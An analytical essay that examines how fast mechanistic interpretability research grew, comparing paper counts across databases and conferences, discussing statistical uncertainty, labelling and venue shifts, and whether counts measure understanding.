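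To see how much this matters, treat the yearly counts as random draws around some true rate. Of the 26 papers from 2022 and 2024 together, 3 were from 2022. This is like tossing a weighted coin 26 times and getting 3 heads. If p is the coin's chance of heads, the true growth is:

growth = (1 − p) / p

The standard 95% range for p runs from about 2.45%, which implies 40-fold growth, to 30.2%, which implies 2.3-fold growth. The true growth could therefore be about the same as explainable AI's, far higher, or almost anything in between. Explainable AI has much larger counts, so the same method gives it a range of only 1.9-fold to 2.3-fold.

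Mechanistic interpretability probably did grow faster than explainable AI, at least as a phrase in this database. If the two had grown at the same rate, a split as lopsided as 3 to 23 would occur by chance about 1.5% of the time. But this calculation assumes that papers arrive independently, and they actually arrive in batches when the database adds a conference's proceedings, so the true uncertainty is larger.

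### Where the landmark papers appeared

The most influential works of these years show how much a search of journals and conference proceedings can miss.

| Work | First public | Where it appeared | Could such a database include it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* | 2022 | Anthropic's website | No |
| *Toy Models of Superposition* | 2022 | Anthropic's website | No |
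| *Interpretability in the Wild* | 2022 | ICLR 2023, a conference | Yes, under 2023 |
| *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* | 2023 | ICLR 2023 | Yes |
| *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* | 2023 | NeurIPS 2023, a conference | Yes |
| *Towards Monosemanticity* | 2023 | Anthropic's website | No |
| Cunningham and colleagues' paper on sparse autoencoders | 2023 | ICLR 2024 | Yes, under 2024 |
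| *Scaling Monosemanticity* | 2024 | Anthropic's website | No |
| *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* | 2024 | A journal | Yes |

"Yes" here means only that the work was formally published. Whether the search found it also depends on which conferences Web of Science covers and whether the phrase is in the title, abstract or keywords.

None of the three 2022 works in the table could have been among the 3 papers counted for that year, because two were on Anthropic's website and the third came out in conference proceedings the following year. The 2022 count, which is the baseline for the 7.7-fold growth, therefore leaves out the best-known research of that year.

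The gap is also large when measured in people. In the April 2024 *Circuits Updates*, Anthropic's interpretability team estimated that the field had perhaps 50 full-time positions. Anthropic had 17 of them, about a third, and the team published its main papers on its own website.

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka recognize the importance of unindexed work. Their list of milestones includes seven works from 2022 and 2023, among them the demonstration of superposition, which the search could not have found. The list has nothing from 2024, the year with the most papers in their count. This may just mean that milestones take time to recognize, but it shows that the number of papers is only loosely related to the number of important ones.

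Researchers who try to cover the field, rather than count uses of a phrase, include much more work. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a literature review, accepts preprints and technical reports as well as peer-reviewed papers. For *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) assembled a database of about 13,000 studies on the mechanisms of AI, to guide an AI system that does such research. The dates and criteria differ too much to calculate a growth rate from these figures, but the figure of 23 gives little idea of how many studies could count as relevant.

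### Counts from other databases and conferences

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's main chart uses Scopus, a different database, and includes preprints. It shows notable growth since 2020, which they connect with the introduction of the term "mechanistic interpretability". Searching for the term alone returned more publications than searching for it together with "machine learning". They attribute the difference to papers from other sciences, but some of it could come from relevant papers that the narrower search missed, since an abstract about circuits in GPT-2 may not contain the words "machine learning".

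A more useful count covers the conferences where AI researchers publish much of their best work. In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) collected 80,814 papers accepted by five major conferences between 2017 and 2025. They used software to extract topics from titles and authors' keywords, then merged different spellings of the same topic.

| Year | Papers on mechanistic interpretability | All accepted papers | Share |
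|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13 | 12,121 | 0.11% |
| 2024 | 27 | 14,399 | 0.19% |
| 2025 | 100 | 19,800 | 0.51% |

The number of papers on mechanistic interpretability rose 3.7-fold in 2025, while the total number of papers rose 1.4-fold, so the topic's share rose 2.7-fold. This is better evidence of growth than the Web of Science figures, because the counts are larger and the set of conferences is fixed. The coin-tossing method gives a range of about 2.4 to 6 for the 3.7-fold rise, which is still wide but much narrower than the range of 2 to 40.

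One reason for caution is that the 3.7 comes from topics that Khanbayov and Kurban selected partly for their fast growth in 2025, and a topic picked for an exceptional year will often grow more slowly the next. Another is that their method depends on authors' choice of words and leaves out workshops, where new topics often appear first.

Workshops are also an imperfect measure. The organizers of the first academic workshop on the subject called it "a lagging indicator of mech interp gaining legitimacy as an academic field" in *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024*. The second, at NeurIPS 2025, attracted over 600 people, according to *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for a third at ICML 2026. That is a lot of interest in a field that had perhaps 50 full-time positions in April 2024, but many attendees may just have been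 curious.

The number of submissions would be a poor guide to growth because the rules have changed. The ICML 2024 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop refused papers that a conference or journal had already accepted. The 2026 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop welcomed papers already accepted for ICML's main conference and papers under review at NeurIPS. Adding workshop and conference totals together could therefore count the same research two or three times.

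The workshops' scope was also broad. In 2024, the organizers invited software, negative results, position pieces and work that wasn't "traditional" mechanistic interpretability. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Reminder* (2025) advertised an "Expanded Scope" that covered any work that helps people understand models. An increase in submissions under those rules could come from people who had been doing similar work for years.

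### The forecast for 2027

Khanbayov and Kurban suggest that the five conferences could accept 300 to 500 papers on mechanistic interpretability a year by 2027. They argue that people will have to understand models used in areas such as medicine and law. To reach that range from 100 papers in 2025, the number would have to grow 1.7-fold to 2.2-fold each year, more slowly than it did in 2025.

Their method for spotting promising topics gives the forecast only limited support. It flags a topic that is recent, has grown at least 2.5-fold in one of the last two years, appears at three or more of the five conferences and has between 5 and 300 papers a year. To test the method, they set these thresholds using data from 2017 to 2021 and applied them to 223 topics as of 2022. Of the 71 topics it flagged, 19 (27%) at least tripled by 2025, compared with 13.5% of all 223 topics. Some of the others,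 such as federated learning and contrastive learning, were growing fast in 2022 but then levelled off.

Even to reach the low end of the forecast, the topic would have to triple in two years. Only 27% of flagged topics tripled in three years. On this record, mechanistic interpretability is more likely than not to miss the forecast.

The main counterevidence is that the broader topic "interpretability" rose 4.4-fold after 2022 even though the method did not flag it, so the method has underestimated interest in the area before. The conferences are also growing quickly. If they kept growing at their 2025 rate, they would accept about 37,000 papers in 2027, and 300 would be only 0.8% of them.

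### A smaller share of safety research

Interpretability's share of AI safety papers, however, fell from 55.9% in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025, according to *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026). The study, which is mainly about how safety research treats racial harm, used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences by their titles and abstracts.

The number of interpretability papers still rose, because safety research as a whole grew from 34 papers to 1,282. The percentages imply about 19 interpretability papers in 2020 and 417 in 2025, a 22-fold increase, while the total number of papers at these conferences rose only 2.9-fold. Interpretability therefore grew much faster than AI research in general, but more slowly than the rest of safety research.

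| | 2020 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | 6,946 | 20,160 | 2.9-fold |
| Safety papers | 34 | 1,282 | 38-fold |
| Interpretability papers (approximate) | 19 | 417 | 22-fold |
| Other safety papers (approximate) | 15 | 865 | 58-fold |

The 2020 share is uncertain because it is based on only 34 papers, and Silva marks years with fewer than 50 as unstable. A standard calculation gives a range of 39% to 71%. Even 39% is above the 2025 share, so the share probably fell, but it is unclear by how much.

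Silva attributes the change to the rise of chatbots. Once companies deployed them widely, more researchers began to study how to attack language models, train them to behave and build safeguards around them. Such work grew from 18% of safety papers to 60%. Interpretability's share may have shrunk because researchers had more models with urgent problems to work on, rather than because they lost faith in it.

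This count also covers more than mechanistic interpretability in the narrow sense. Silva includes any research that gives general insight into how models represent information or reason, even in toy models, and a small amount of work on monitoring. Silva puts explanations meant for people affected by an AI system's decisions in a separate ethics category. One advantage of this breadth is that a paper can count without using the phrase "mechanistic interpretability". Silva counted 417 papers for 2025, while Khanbayov and Kurban found 100 by topic label at a different but overlapping set of conferences, which suggests that many relevant papers don't use the phrase prominently.

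### Four reasons for a count to rise

A rising count can mean that people are doing more research. It can also mean that they are using a new name for research they were already doing, that they have started publishing it in places a database covers, or that there are more AI papers of every kind.

The second and third possibilities are easier to see as a calculation. Leaving aside papers from other sciences, the search finds:

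papers found = relevant works × share in indexed venues × share using the phrase

The table uses invented numbers to show three ways of getting from 3 to 23.

| | 2022 | 2024, only research grows | 2024, everything changes | 2024, no extra research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant works | 40 | 307 | 80 | 40 |
| Share in indexed venues | 25% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Share using the phrase | 30% | 30% | 57.5% | 77% |
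| Papers found | 3 | 23 | 23 | 23 |

In the last column, the search finds 23 papers even though researchers did no more work than in 2022. That case is extreme, but the middle one is plausible because both shares probably rose in those years.

Researchers began moving from blogs and forums to indexed venues in mid-2023. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, some people in the AI safety community argued against publishing interpretability research because it might help others build more dangerous systems. Once researchers started submitting to conferences, the database could include work that it would have missed a year earlier.

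The label was spreading too. One section of Saphra and Wiegreffe's history is titled "We are all mechanistic now". Language researchers adopted the term partly to take part in the discussion, and partly because charities had given millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic interpretability and students wanted supervisors who worked on it.

Barez and colleagues say that scattered research communities have converged under the term "mechanistic interpretability", and that much earlier work, including studies of neural networks from 1986 and 1991, now counts as part of its history. A keyword count misses earlier work whose abstracts don't use the term, so a research tradition that adopts a new name seems to start from nothing.

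General growth alone can't explain the increase. The five conferences that Khanbayov and Kurban studied accepted 1.65 times as many papers in 2024 as in 2022, while the number of interpretability papers rose 7.7-fold. AI assistance could add to general growth in future. Silva reports using Claude Opus 5.5 to find related work, edit text and help review code. The Mechanist system proposes hypotheses about models and runs the experiments itself. If such systems become common, the number of interpretability papers could reach 300 to 500 without more people working on the subject.

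The research itself also grew. Anthropic's interpretability team hired 10 people in 2023 and had 17 in April 2024, so it must have more than doubled. Silva's figures, which don't depend on the phrase, also show growth. A 22-fold increase over five years would be about 3.4-fold every two years at a steady rate. Growth wasn't steady, since safety papers rose from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024, and some of the increase may have come from researchers who used to publish on blogs. Still, 3.4-fold seems a more plausible guess than 7.7-fold for the growth in published research between 2022 and 2024.

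Separating the four explanations would require starting with the research itself instead of a search phrase. Researchers could collect papers, preprints, company reports and forum posts from each year, then have people classify a random sample by content, with the label, date and venue hidden. Comparing the estimated number of relevant works across years would show whether research had increased, and the share that use the phrase would show how far the label had spread. Recording when each work first became public and when it entered a database would show the move from blogs, while the total number of AI papers would account for general growth. AI assistance would be the hardest to measure because the data would depend on authors' disclosures.

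Silva used one definition for every year and reported the total number of papers. But the study leaves out workshops, journals, preprints and company reports, so the rise could reflect new research or research that moved to conferences. It also relies on abstracts, whose wording may change with fashion.

### Papers and understanding

Even a perfect count of research would not measure how well people understand neural networks. For example, three teams published explanations of networks that compose permutations, but the third team found gaps in the first two explanations, so the three papers together don't provide three times as much understanding as the first.

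Researchers can quickly write many papers about a popular method. Saphra and Wiegreffe list eleven works from 2024, including a social media post, that followed the promising results on sparse autoencoders in *Towards Monosemanticity*. Several of them improved how researchers train or test autoencoders. The follow-up work helped researchers learn what autoencoders can and cannot do, but its volume in 2024 did not indicate that Google DeepMind would get disappointing results a year later.

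A false theory can still be useful, so subtracting the papers that turned out to be wrong wouldn't help. In the April 2024 *Circuits Updates*, Tom Henighan of Anthropic gives the example of caloric theory, which wrongly held that heat is a massless fluid that repels itself. Sadi Carnot used it to work out principles of heat engines that engineers still use. Henighan thinks the superposition hypothesis may also turn out to be false and still be useful.

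The models also change. Barez and colleagues describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow. Researchers could therefore learn more every year and still understand a smaller part of the newest model.

A direct measure would test explanations instead of counting papers. Each year, researchers could take a random set of prompts, explain what a model does on each one, and check how often the explanations predict the effect of changing the model's internals. They would need to test an old model to see whether their methods had improved, and a new one to see whether those methods were keeping up with newer models. Lindsey and colleagues estimated that attribution graphs work for one prompt in four, which is a rough first figure of this kind, but they didn't use a random sample.
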